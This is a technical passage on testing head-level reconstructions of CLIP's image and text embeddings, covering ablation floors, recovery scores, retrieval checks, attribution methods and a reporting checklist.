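- **Matching pursuit without the coherence term.** This gave good reconstructions, but the concepts were often unrelated even in sets of five.
- **COMP.** It came close to plain matching pursuit in reconstruction while keeping the sets coherent.

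Both scores improved towards the last layer. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* suggests that earlier layers hold simpler features and that the final projection may not suit the vectors from those layers. The second explanation can't apply to direct contributions, because everything a head adds to the class token reaches the embedding through that projection.

Even with 50 concepts, the average cosine over the last four layers stays below 0.7 in the supplement's plots, so the reconstructions miss at least half of the squared length. ConceptNet did better than three smaller pools, as expected, since a larger pool offers more candidates. Fifty vectors chosen from 1.35 million random ones would reach a cosine of about 0.89 in the shared space. The uneven distribution of the text embeddings and the ban on negative weights may explain some of the shortfall. Some also comes from how SITH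 maps its reconstructions back to the residual stream.

### Adding the image mean to a direction

To compare each $v_j$ with texts, SITH moves it into the shared space by applying the final layer normalisation and the projection, and scales the result to length 1 to get $\tilde v$. It then subtracts the mean image embedding $\mu$ to reduce the modality gap and scales to length 1 again. The mean comes from CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million image–text pairs, so the method uses some data even though the paper calls it data-free. After choosing the concepts, SITH adds $\mu$ back to their weighted sum and rescales.

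The reversal is not exact, because the second rescaling discards the length of $\tilde v-\mu$. The reversal error is small with a perfect set of concepts and grows as the fit gets worse. The table shows a direction originally perpendicular to $\mu$, with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=0.5$ and a fitting error perpendicular to both.

| Cosine of the concept sum with the centred vector | Cosine of the result with $\tilde v$ | Cosine of the result with $\mu$ |
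|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

At a fit of 0.5, the reconstruction resembles the average image slightly more than the direction it is meant to replace. A head multiplies $v_j$ by a coefficient that differs from image to image, so the reconstructed head adds a varying amount of the average image to the embedding. Restoring the mean to a complete image embedding would instead add the same vector every time. Zero-shot accuracy may not reveal the varying contribution if the mean adds roughly the same score to every class.

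### Leaving the final normalisation in place

To return to the residual stream, SITH multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of the projection $P$, which undoes $P$ as far as possible. SITH does not undo the layer normalisation before $P$. The researchers tried inverting the normalisation's learned scale and shift, but left this step out because it gave worse results.

This lowers the cosine for reasons unrelated to the concepts. In ViT-L/14, the projection discards 256 of the stream's 1,024 dimensions, and no pseudo-inverse can restore them. A random direction in the stream would lose a quarter of its squared length, which limits the cosine to 0.87 even if the concepts were perfect. The learned scale $\gamma$ causes a further mismatch. SITH multiplies $v_j$ by $\gamma$ when mapping it to the shared space but doesn't divide by $\gamma$ when mapping it back, and the model then multiplies the reconstructed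 vector by $\gamma$ again.

One can measure the error the round trip introduces by sending each vector through it without replacing the vector with concepts. The resulting cosine and accuracy are the best that any set of concepts could achieve under this procedure. Skipping the mapping back is even simpler. A test of direct contributions needs only the head's writing directions in the shared space, so one can approximate $P(\gamma\odot v_j)$ with texts, multiply the approximation by the original coefficients and edit the final sum.

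### The accuracy test on the last layer

To test accuracy, the researchers replaced the writing directions of all 16 heads in layer 23 with their reconstructions. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, Stanford Cars, Flowers 102 and Oxford Pets with different numbers of concepts. As a lower baseline, they also set all the layer's heads to zero. They report that the reconstructions caused negligible losses relative to the original model.

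How much this proves depends on how far accuracy falls when the last layer's heads are zeroed, because the other 23 layers keep their original weights. If zeroing the heads lowers accuracy on a dataset by only two points, a reconstruction that loses half a point has lost a quarter of what it could lose. Mean ablation would give a stricter baseline than zeroing.

The reconstructed layer also keeps the original's exact attention weights, reading directions and singular values, so each image still has 1,024 correct coefficients, and only the directions they multiply are approximate. To test whether the concepts matter, one could swap the reconstructed directions among the singular vectors of the same head. If accuracy stays high, the descriptions contribute little to it.

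Accuracy could plausibly survive such modest cosines for two reasons. The researchers suggest that the missing part of each vector is noise that no concept describes and no task needs. Alternatively, the missing part may carry information, but the errors of 1,024 directions mostly don't lie along the differences between class texts. Measuring accuracy with only the missing parts would help decide between these explanations. If those parts are noise, accuracy should fall to its lowest level.

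### Learned pieces for each head

A head's own weights limit SITH to 64 directions per head, which may still be too few if the head encodes hundreds of concepts. Liu and colleagues, in their study of written words in images, instead trained a sparse transcoder, a network that predicts a block's output from a small number of active units. Each head has its own encoder, which turns the head's output $x_h$ into many more units than the head has dimensions. One shared decoder then predicts the output $o$ of the whole attention block:

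$$z=\sigma\bigl([W_1x_1,\dots,W_Hx_H]+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat o=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function. Training minimises $\lVert o-\hat o\rVert^2$, with an optional penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ that keeps most units at zero.

A low training error would show that the units reproduce the attention block, but not that each head's units reproduce that head. The shared decoder can use the units of one head to correct errors in another whenever their outputs are correlated. It can also assign a unit a direction that the unit's head never writes in. The squared error also gives equal weight to directions that change predictions and directions that the final projection discards.

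Liu and colleagues' defence against misleading text changes the attention of CLIP's original heads and doesn't put $\hat o$ back into the model. Its success therefore supports their choice of heads but doesn't show how good the reconstruction is. One could test the reconstruction by inserting $\hat o$ into the final sum in place of $o$ and measuring centred cosine and agreement with CLIP's predictions, using the average of $o$ as the baseline. Repeating this with a separate decoder for each head, trained only on that head's output, would show how much the shared decoder relies on other heads.

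## Run the test on the text embedding

A prediction depends on the class texts as much as on the image, so the text embeddings need the same tests. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a head-level reconstruction of CLIP's text embeddings, so most of the procedure has to come from the architecture.

### The sum at the end-of-text token

The base text encoder of Radford and colleagues has 12 layers of 8 heads and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a start token in front and an end token behind. Attention is causal, which means that each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. CLIP reads the embedding at the end token. As *ReFACT* (2023), a method for editing this encoder, points out, the end token can gather information from all the others. If $e$ is its position, the column that CLIP reads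 after the last layer is

$$[Z^L]_e=[Z^0]_e+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl(b_O^l+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{e}x_i^{l,h}\Bigr)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_e.$$

The terms $x_i^{l,h}$ have the same form as for images but use the text encoder's weights. The encoder then applies a final layer normalisation and a linear projection, and freezing the normalisation turns each term into a vector in the shared space. The base model has 109 components (96 heads, 12 MLPs and the initial token), plus biases.

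The inner sum stops at $e$. CLIP pads short texts to a fixed length, and *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the encoder does not mask the padding, so the padded positions pick up information from the text. These positions come after the end token, so they can't affect the embedding. Code that reads the embedding from the last padded position will fail the numerical check.

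Causal attention also makes many of the heads' inputs identical across texts. The start token attends only to itself, so its column is the same for every text in every layer. With the template "An image of a {class}", the same is true of every column before the class name. A head's contribution from those positions can differ between classes only through its attention weights. The initial token varies more than it does for images, because the end token's starting vector includes a position vector and so has a different value for each text length.

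Some CLIP variants need a different sum. *DiT-Air* (2025) compares the causal text encoder with a bidirectional one that averages over all positions. The two perform about equally well on zero-shot classification and retrieval, but in the bidirectional encoder every position contributes to the embedding and no column stays fixed across texts.

### Few texts, and errors that reach every image

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images but only 1,000 class texts, and Waterbirds has only two class texts. With so few texts, some reconstructions are trivially good. A head's output varies in at most $K-1$ directions across $K$ texts, so nine principal components reproduce every head's output exactly on a ten-class task. Fitting the directions on a large collection of captions and testing them on the class texts avoids this problem.

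The choice of replacement has a different effect here. Let $t_k$ be the text embedding of class $k$ before rescaling, $c_k$ the removed part and $r$ a constant that replaces it in every class. The class's score for an image $z$ becomes

$$\frac{\langle z,\,t_k-c_k\rangle+\langle z,r\rangle}{\lVert t_k-c_k+r\rVert}.$$

The term $\langle z,r\rangle$ is the same for all classes, whereas a constant on the image side adds a different amount to each class score. Zero ablation and mean ablation would therefore give identical predictions if the rebuilt texts all had the same length. Their lengths vary, so $r$ still matters through the denominator, and each rebuilt text has to be rescaled to length 1. Without rescaling, a text that is 5% longer than the others gets a 5% higher score on every image where its score is positive.

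An error in an image embedding affects only that image, but an error in a class's text embedding changes that class's score on every image. The worst case is an error along the average image embedding. If the average cosine between images is 0.5, the mean image embedding has length 0.71, and a text error of length 0.05 in that direction shifts the class's score by about 0.035 on average, even though the rebuilt text embedding may still have a cosine of 0.999 with the original. A class that loses 0.035 may never be predicted, which lowers ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points because each class has only 50 validation images. A class that gains 0.035 can be predicted for images previously assigned to many other classes. Counting how many images are assigned to each class before and after the replacement reveals both problems.

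### The influence of the template

Some small changes in wording affect CLIP much more than others. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays that express the same finding as a negation ("No pneumonia is seen") or an affirmative equivalent ("Aerated alveoli are seen"). CLIP's accuracy was 15.4 points higher on the affirmative versions. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) inserted "some" into captions such as "There are tennis players", and accuracy on their task fell only from 69.1% to 68.6%. A reconstruction that works with one template may therefore fail with another, so the test should cover several.

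In an ensemble of 80 templates, each class vector is an average of 80 text embeddings, so each embedding has to be rebuilt and rescaled before averaging. Errors that differ between templates partly cancel in the average, so the ensemble can pass the test even when single prompts fail.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to separate the template from the class. It approximates the embedding of a composite text by a sum of "ideal words", vectors that each represent one ingredient of the text. For example, combining "a blue", "a red" and "a green" with "bike" and "house" gives six texts. The approximation replaces each text's embedding with the sum of a common mean, a colour vector and an object vector. Plain averages minimise the squared error, so the colour vector for green is the average embedding of the green texts minus the overall mean. Trager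 and colleagues report that these sums often approximate CLIP's embeddings well. The sums miss the part of the meaning that depends on the combination, as in "green house".

The same averages work for class $k$ and template $j$:

$$t_{k,j}=u_0+u_k+v_j+q_{k,j}.$$

The template vector $v_j$ is the same for every class, so it can't change the ranking except through differences in embedding length. A template affects predictions mainly through $q_{k,j}$, the part specific to the combination of class and template. Because averaging is linear, one can split each head's contribution in the same way, and the heads' parts add up to the parts of the whole embedding. This split would show whether a reconstruction loses information about the classes or only about the template. Trager and colleagues split the final embedding by its content and did not look at heads.

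### Replace one side, then the other, then both

The test has three runs, all with the same images and prompts:

1. Rebuild the class texts and keep the original image embeddings.
2. Rebuild the image embeddings and keep the original class texts.
3. Rebuild both.

Write the rebuilt image as $z+\delta$ and the rebuilt text, after rescaling, as $w+\varepsilon$. Their inner product is

$$\langle z+\delta,\,w+\varepsilon\rangle=\langle z,w\rangle+\langle\delta,w\rangle+\langle z,\varepsilon\rangle+\langle\delta,\varepsilon\rangle.$$

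The first run measures the effect of $\langle z,\varepsilon\rangle$, and the second measures the effect of $\langle\delta,w\rangle$. Only the third run includes the product of the two errors.

Two one-sided errors that are harmless separately can add up, as two replacements within the image sum can. But the joint run can fail even when the one-sided runs show no error. Suppose an image has the embedding (1.0, 0.9, 0), class A has (0.8, 0.6, 0) and class B has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The rebuilt image is (1.0, 0.9, 0.2), and the rebuilt texts are (0.8, 0.6, −0.1) for A and (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) for B.

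| Image | Class texts | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.34 | 1.32 | A |
| Original | Rebuilt | 1.34 | 1.32 | A |
| Rebuilt | Original | 1.34 | 1.32 | A |
| Rebuilt | Rebuilt | 1.32 | 1.34 | B |

The rebuilt image embedding has a cosine of 0.99 with the original, and each rebuilt text has 0.995. The rebuilt texts have equal lengths, so rescaling them would not change the ranking. All the errors lie along the third direction, where the original vectors have no component. An image error in that direction doesn't affect the ranking unless the texts also have errors there.

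Something similar could happen in CLIP, since Dhimoïla and colleagues found directions that are active almost only for images or only for texts. The product of the two errors is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$, which is about 0.2 when the cosine is 0.9 for both image and text. Two errors in unrelated directions of a 768-dimensional space would typically give only 0.007. Even 0.007 is not negligible next to a lead of 0.01 or 0.02.

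Measuring the product requires no further runs. If $S$ is the score for a given pair of embeddings, then

$$\langle\delta,\varepsilon\rangle=S(\hat z,\hat w)-S(\hat z,w)-S(z,\hat w)+S(z,w).$$

Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the accuracy losses in a joint test, so one would need the one-sided runs to tell whether the images, the texts or the product caused them.

### Retrieval in both directions

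Retrieval uses far more varied texts than classification, because every image comes with its own caption. The model can rank images for each caption or captions for each image. Lin and colleagues scored their ablations of image heads by how well the model retrieved the image for each caption. Ranking captions for each image is at least as important for testing the text encoder.

Each search direction misses one kind of error. Suppose the error in a caption's embedding adds 0.03 to its similarity with every image. The order of the images for that caption stays the same, so searching for images misses the error. But when the model searches for captions, this one ranks too high for every image. An error that raises one image's similarity to all texts equally doesn't affect classification or the search for captions, but that image ranks too high for every caption.

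As with classification, agreement between the original and the rebuilt model on the top-ranked item belongs next to recall.

### What researchers have measured in the text encoder

The head-level studies by Gandelsman and colleagues, Yasser and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues decompose the image encoder, as does *From Weights to Concepts*. The closest work on text heads is an ablation by Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*. They tested CheXagent, a CLIP-based model for chest X-rays, and two versions they had fine-tuned to handle negation better. In all three models, they set the outputs of the 96 text heads to zero, one at a time, while the encoder processed "No evidence of pleural effusion," and recorded how much the text's similarity to one X-ray changed.

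In the original model, only a few scattered heads had much effect. In the version trained on pairs of opposite statements, the heads that supported the similarity clustered in the middle and late layers. Vu and Sheshappanavar interpret these heads as processing negation, but the experiment can't establish that, because removing a head that recognises "pleural effusion" would also change the similarity. Repeating the ablations with "Evidence of pleural effusion" and comparing the changes would help. So would testing more prompts and images, since the study used only one of each. The study measures the influence of single heads, including on later layers, but it never rebuilds the embedding from a chosen group of heads, so it can't show which heads are enough to reproduce it.

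Quantmeyer and colleagues instead traced where the encoder holds information about negation. They paired image captions with false alternatives, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". While the encoder processed the sentence without "no", they replaced its state at one layer and one position with the state from the negated sentence. They measured what share of the original difference in similarity the replacement restored.

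In layers 0 to 3, where layer 0 is the input, nearly all the effect was at the position of "no". At layer 4 it moved to the last two positions, and from layer 8 onwards it was concentrated at the end token. The effect had to start at "no" and finish at the end token, because the input sentences differ only at "no" and CLIP reads only the end token, so the informative result is how early it moved. About 8% of the heads attended selectively to "no", mostly in early layers, and the strongest was in layer 4. They attended to it just as much when CLIP chose the wrong caption, so this attention doesn't explain its mistakes.

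Abbasi and colleagues found a similar pattern with chest X-ray captions, though they contrasted "no edema" with "severe edema", so their signal may include severity as well as negation. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), a study of image generators, also points to early layers. Restoring the output of the text encoder's first attention layer at the subject's last word was usually enough to recover an image that fitted the caption, but restoring layer 4 or 5 was not.

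These early effects would be largely invisible in the text-side sum, which credits whichever later head carries the information to the end token.

In the tracing results, the transfer starts around layer 4, so a first test could keep the heads from layer 4 to layer 12 (72 of the 96), average everything else, and then narrow the group. The caption pairs of Quantmeyer and colleagues would make a demanding test, because a reconstruction that loses the word "no" could still have a high cosine similarity to the original embedding. CLIP itself often picks the wrong caption in these pairs, so the test should measure how often the reconstruction agrees with CLIP's choices.

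## Read a partial recovery

When a reconstruction loses three points of accuracy, we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether it kept nearly everything it was meant to keep or lost a fifth of it.

### The floor decides the verdict

The floor is the score that remains after one removes the part under test altogether. Recovery is the share of the distance between the floor and the original score that the reconstruction regains:

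$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{reconstruction}-\text{floor}}{\text{original}-\text{floor}}.$$

Suppose the original model scores 75% and the reconstruction 72%. If removing the part lowers accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance on ImageNet, recovery is 71.9/74.9, or 96%. If removing it lowers accuracy only to 60%, recovery is 12/15, or 80%.

For the same reason, a test that replaces one layer and a test that replaces four are not comparable without their floors. Here is an invented example:

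| Layers replaced | Original | Floor | Reconstruction | Points lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 75% | 70% | 73% | 2 | 60% |
| Last four layers | 75% | 5% | 68% | 7 | 90% |

The four-layer reconstruction is better even though it loses more accuracy points, because in the one-layer test the untouched layers keep accuracy at 70% even if the reconstruction is worthless.

Sometimes you can work out the floor from the design of the test. In their test of text descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged everything outside the last four attention layers. Averaging those layers as well would give every image the same embedding and an accuracy of 0.1%, so their accuracy of 72.77% is a recovery of 96.7%. *From Weights to Concepts* replaces only the last layer and plots its floor, which is much less obvious, next to the results.

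The floor also depends on whether a removed layer is zeroed or replaced by its average. Suppose the original model scores 75%, zeroing the layer leaves 60%, and averaging it leaves 70%. A reconstruction that scores 72% then recovers 80% by the first floor and 40% by the second. The floor should use the same replacement that the reconstruction uses for the parts it leaves out. To judge the texts alone, the "original" score should be the one with the late heads intact and everything else averaged.

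Recovery is unreliable when the floor is close to the original. If 5% of 50,000 images change between right and wrong, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.05/50{,}000}$, or 0.1 points. If the floor is two points below the original, an error of that size shifts recovery by five percentage points. With 5,000 images the shift is about 16 percentage points, and it is better to report the accuracies without a ratio.

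The formula also works for the other measures. Recovery can exceed 100% for accuracy, because a reconstruction may correct some of CLIP's mistakes, but not for agreement with CLIP, where the original scores 100% by definition. Centred cosine and explained variance are 0 for the mean embedding and 1 for the original, so they already measure recovery when the reconstruction replaces the whole embedding. When it replaces only one layer, their floor has to be measured too.

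### Locating a shortfall

Simplifying the embedding one step at a time shows where the score falls. In this invented example, the final reconstruction uses 20 texts for each late head:

| Reconstruction | Accuracy | Loss at this step | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | – | – |
| Late heads in full, everything else averaged | 74% | 1 | Omitted components |
| 20 principal components per head | 72% | 2 | Too few directions |
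| 20 texts per head from a very large pool | 70% | 2 | Information that no text in the pool expresses |
| 20 texts per head from the original pool | 67% | 3 | Concepts missing from the original pool |

The first loss doesn't depend on the texts, so better texts can't reduce it. Restoring the MLPs, the early attention layers and the initial token one group at a time shows which group matters.

If 20 principal components recover too little, more directions are needed, and adding them should raise the score for both principal components and texts. Explained variance allows a clearer comparison between the two here, because texts can beat principal components on accuracy.

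One can test the pool by adding candidate texts while keeping the number of selected texts fixed. Extra candidates improve the fit even if they are meaningless, so a second run should add the same number of random vectors to the original pool. Only a gain beyond that of the second run is evidence that the original pool lacked the right concepts.

Whatever remains unrecovered may still be describable in words that the word list lacks. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split CLIP's embeddings into learned components and matched each component with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Many strongly active components matched none of the names well. The researchers could still name a good number of them by looking at the images that activated them most, which showed clip art, computer-game graphics, watermarks and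 car logos.

Other components were harder to name. Dreyer and colleagues examined 17,455 components in ViT-L/14, and for most of them, the images that activated the component most strongly looked less alike than expected. Weakly active components tended to be the least coherent (the correlation between coherence and activation was 0.75), so some of them may be noise.

The same approach works for what remains of a head's output after subtracting its text version. One looks at the images where the remainder is largest and tries to write a sentence describing what they share. If adding that sentence to the pool closes the gap, the pool was incomplete. If the images clearly share something but no sentence has an embedding near the remainder, the information probably has no equivalent in CLIP's text encoder. If the images share nothing visible, the next step is to remove only the remainder and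 measure agreement with CLIP. If agreement stays the same, the remainder doesn't matter for this task.

A reconstruction can also fail because the test images differ from those used to fit it, as probably happened when Dhimoïla and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on LAION to ImageNet. Testing on unseen images from the fitting dataset separates this cause from the others. If the reconstruction works there, it has enough directions and an adequate pool for that kind of image. Refitting on half of the new dataset and testing on the other half then shows how much can be recovered. Updating only the averages is worth trying first, because a wrong average shifts every image by the same vector and is easy to correct, whereas missing directions lose differences between images.

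The last possible cause is that the replacements interact. The experimenter can check this by replacing each group of components separately, then all of them together, and recording how much the predicted class's lead over a fixed rival changes each time. These changes add up exactly when the replacements are made in the final sum and the normalisation is frozen, so replacements that are harmless separately can change a prediction together without interacting. Reducing any one of the errors far enough would then restore the prediction. If the joint change differs from the sum of the separate ones, the experimenter has recomputed the normalisation, rerun the network so that the outputs of later layers changed, or rebuilt the class texts as well as the images.

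### When high recovery misleads

A recovery score can be high simply because many directions were used, since any 60 independent directions in a head's 64-dimensional space keep nearly all of its output. The score is therefore best reported alongside the score for the same number of random vectors. If the texts recover 96% and the random vectors 94%, the choice of texts accounts for only two percentage points.

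The task may also be too easy. Even with many classes, CLIP may separate them by such wide margins that a poor reconstruction still classifies images correctly. To check, one can run the same reconstruction on a task with finer distinctions, such as telling terrier breeds apart, or look at the centred cosine, which doesn't depend on the classes.

Errors in different heads can cancel. If $e_h$ is the error in head $h$'s contribution, the squared error of the whole embedding is

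$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_h e_h\Bigr\rVert^2=\sum_h\lVert e_h\rVert^2+\sum_{h\neq h'}\langle e_h,e_{h'}\rangle.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the last sum is close to zero, so the left side divided by the first sum on the right is about 1. A ratio well below 1 means that the errors cancel.

Even when the heads' errors are unrelated, the total is recovered more accurately than the individual heads. Suppose 64 heads each contribute a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and each has an unrelated error of length 0.5. The contributions add up to a length of 64, but the errors add up to only about $0.5\times\sqrt{64}=4$, so the total is off by about 6% even though each head is off by 50%. The effect is smaller in CLIP because its heads don't all write in the same direction, but a claim about a single head still needs that head's own explained variance.

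Using test images to compute the averages can also inflate recovery. The effect is negligible for a single average over 50,000 images, but it grows quickly when the experimenter fits more parameters to fewer images. For example, sixty directions fitted to 50 images could reproduce the outputs for those images exactly, even if they did badly on new ones. Fitting everything on one set of images and measuring recovery on another avoids the problem.

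### Averages can hide a failing class

Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a weight of one thousandth in the overall accuracy. If a reconstruction misclassified every image in ten classes that CLIP had classified with 75% accuracy, and matched CLIP's accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.75 points.

The skin-lesion experiment by Dreyer and colleagues shows how large such a hidden failure can be. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma from other lesions using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Adding red colouring to the test images lowered accuracy on melanoma from 80.5% to 59.9% but raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so the average of the two fell by only about three points. The experiment changed the images rather than the embedding's components, but a reconstruction that misrepresents one colour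 direction could have the same effect.

In a milder example on Waterbirds, *From Weights to Concepts* deleted random directions. Overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points (from 73.5% to 72.0%), but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell by 2.8 points.

Results for single classes are noisy, though. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so an accuracy of 75% in one class has a standard error of about six points, and some of the 1,000 classes will seem to collapse by chance. Counting changed predictions is more sensitive. If the reconstruction changes 5% of predictions overall, a class has 2.5 changes on average. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce even one class with ten or more, so such a class deserves a closer look.

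### What no reconstruction score shows

Even a recovery of 100% wouldn't establish that a head's label is right or that the head causes the behaviour it seems to explain.

The skin-lesion experiment tested both more directly. Dreyer and colleagues first found that two of the components with the most influence on the classifier responded to red or pink backgrounds. They predicted that adding red to an image would push the classifier towards "not melanoma", which they could test without the decomposition, and the experiment confirmed it. They then trained a second classifier on embeddings with random variation added along the red direction. Its accuracy on melanoma fell by 5.1 points when they reddened the images, compared with 20.6 for the first classifier. For a head in CLIP, the corresponding evidence would come from changing the image property that its label describes, and from replacing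 the head's output while the network runs.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that CLIP's predictions are well founded, because it would reproduce CLIP's mistakes too. Dreyer and colleagues looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to a wrong class and flagged components that contributed far more than they normally do for that class. After checking these by hand, they had more than 220 cases. In some, the class name had two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine. In others, CLIP seemed to react to one half of a compound such as "Egyptian cat", to text in the image or to a misleading cue.

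### Direct projection can misstate importance

People also use decompositions to rank components by importance. A common shortcut is to project a component's direction into the shared space and take its cosine similarity with the embedding of a class text. The same method is called the logit lens in language models. Dreyer and colleagues argue that the shortcut is a poor guide to which components matter for a particular image.

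Their derivation applies to any component of CLIP's final sum, including a head. Let $c$ be the component's contribution to the embedding $M$, $w$ the class text scaled to length 1, and $y$ the cosine between $M$ and $w$. Ignoring the final normalisation's bias, a first-order estimate of how much $y$ falls when one removes $c$ is

$$R=\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}\bigl(\cos(c,w)-y\cos(c,M)\bigr).$$

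Direct projection keeps only $\cos(c,w)$. It omits both the size of the contribution on this image and the second term in the brackets. That term is there because a component pointing the same way as the whole embedding only makes the embedding longer, which does not change cosine similarity.

For example, take an embedding of (4, 3) and a class text of (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.80:

| Component | Direct projection | Embedding without it | Cosine without it | Fall in cosine |
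|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | (3.2, 2.4) | 0.80 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.71 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Direct projection ranks the first component higher, although removing it changes nothing. The formula ranks the two components correctly, estimating an effect of 0 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

Dreyer and colleagues compared several rankings on ViT-L/14, using 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Their components came from a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 units, 64 of them active at a time, trained on the class token after the last layer. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked components to zero one after another and measured the image's similarity to its class name. They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve, in percent. A lower area means that the top-ranked components mattered more. They ran the test once with a separate ranking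 for each image and once with an average ranking for each class.

| Ranking | Area in the deletion tests |
|---|---|
| Random | 25.3–25.7 |
| Direct projection | 20.0 |
| Projection times activation, and two gradient methods | 16.6–17.7 |

Relative to random deletion, direct projection achieved roughly 60% to 70% of the reduction achieved by the methods in the last row. Ranking by activation alone did about as badly (19.2 to 21.5). In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the most active component sometimes added nothing to the similarity or reduced it, so a large contribution isn't necessarily relevant.

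Other tests in the study favour direct projection. In the insertion test, the researchers started with every component at zero and restored them in order of rank, so a larger area is better. Direct projection scored 29.2, compared with 24.0 for projection times activation and 23.1 for integrated gradients, one of the two gradient methods. Dreyer and colleagues report that similarity recovered fastest with their own method, which multiplies the activation by the gradient. Direct projection probably does well in the insertion test because cosine similarity ignores length, so when little else is in the sum, the direction of the first component matters more than its size. Direct projection also gave the best ranking when the researchers estimated importance from 500 random images instead of images of the class, because it uses no images.

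The study therefore shows that the right ranking depends on the intervention. It has two limits as evidence about heads. All its components come after the last layer, so it doesn't test whether direct contributions misrepresent a head that influences later layers. And it measures similarity to the correct class without comparing that class with the others, so we can't tell from an area of 16.6 how many predictions changed.

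### When direct contributions are enough

Direct projection does worse mostly because it reduces a contribution to its direction. Multiplying the projection by the activation removed most of the disadvantage in the deletion tests. Gandelsman and colleagues take the inner product of a text embedding with the head's output on an image, so their score already includes the output's size.

With frozen normalisation, removing any head or group of heads changes one class's lead over another by exactly the difference between the removed contribution's inner products with the two class texts, however large that contribution is. The correction term in the formula for $R$ isn't needed here, because predictions don't depend on the embedding's length.

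The calculation also needs little compute, because every test can reuse the vectors stored after running the model once per image. For 50,000 images, the outputs of the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 and the sum of everything else take up about 10 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

Direct contributions are therefore enough to support a claim about the final sum, such as "the late heads' contributions and the averages of the rest reproduce CLIP's predictions on ImageNet." Claims such as "CLIP doesn't need its MLPs" or "this head makes CLIP recognise places" require rerunning the network.

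### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a recovery. The last column gives an example, Gandelsman and colleagues' ViT-L/14 test with 60 texts per head.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Architecture, training data, source of the weights | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B |
| Data split | Images for the averages, for fitting and for testing | ImageNet validation set for both the averages and the accuracy |
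| Replacement | Which components, replaced with what, in the final sum or during the run | In the final sum: late heads projected onto 60 texts each, all other MLP and attention terms averaged |
| Floor | Score with the tested part removed by the same replacement | Not reported, but 0.1% by design |
| Random control | Same number of directions or heads, chosen in the same way | TextSpan with 3,498 random vectors, less accurate at every size |
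| Centred cosine | Average over test images, with the original mean subtracted | Not reported |
| Accuracy | Original and reconstruction, with the same prompts | 75.25% and 72.77% |
| Agreement | Share of images with the same predicted class | Not reported |
| Per-class results | Classes or groups with the most changed predictions | Not reported |
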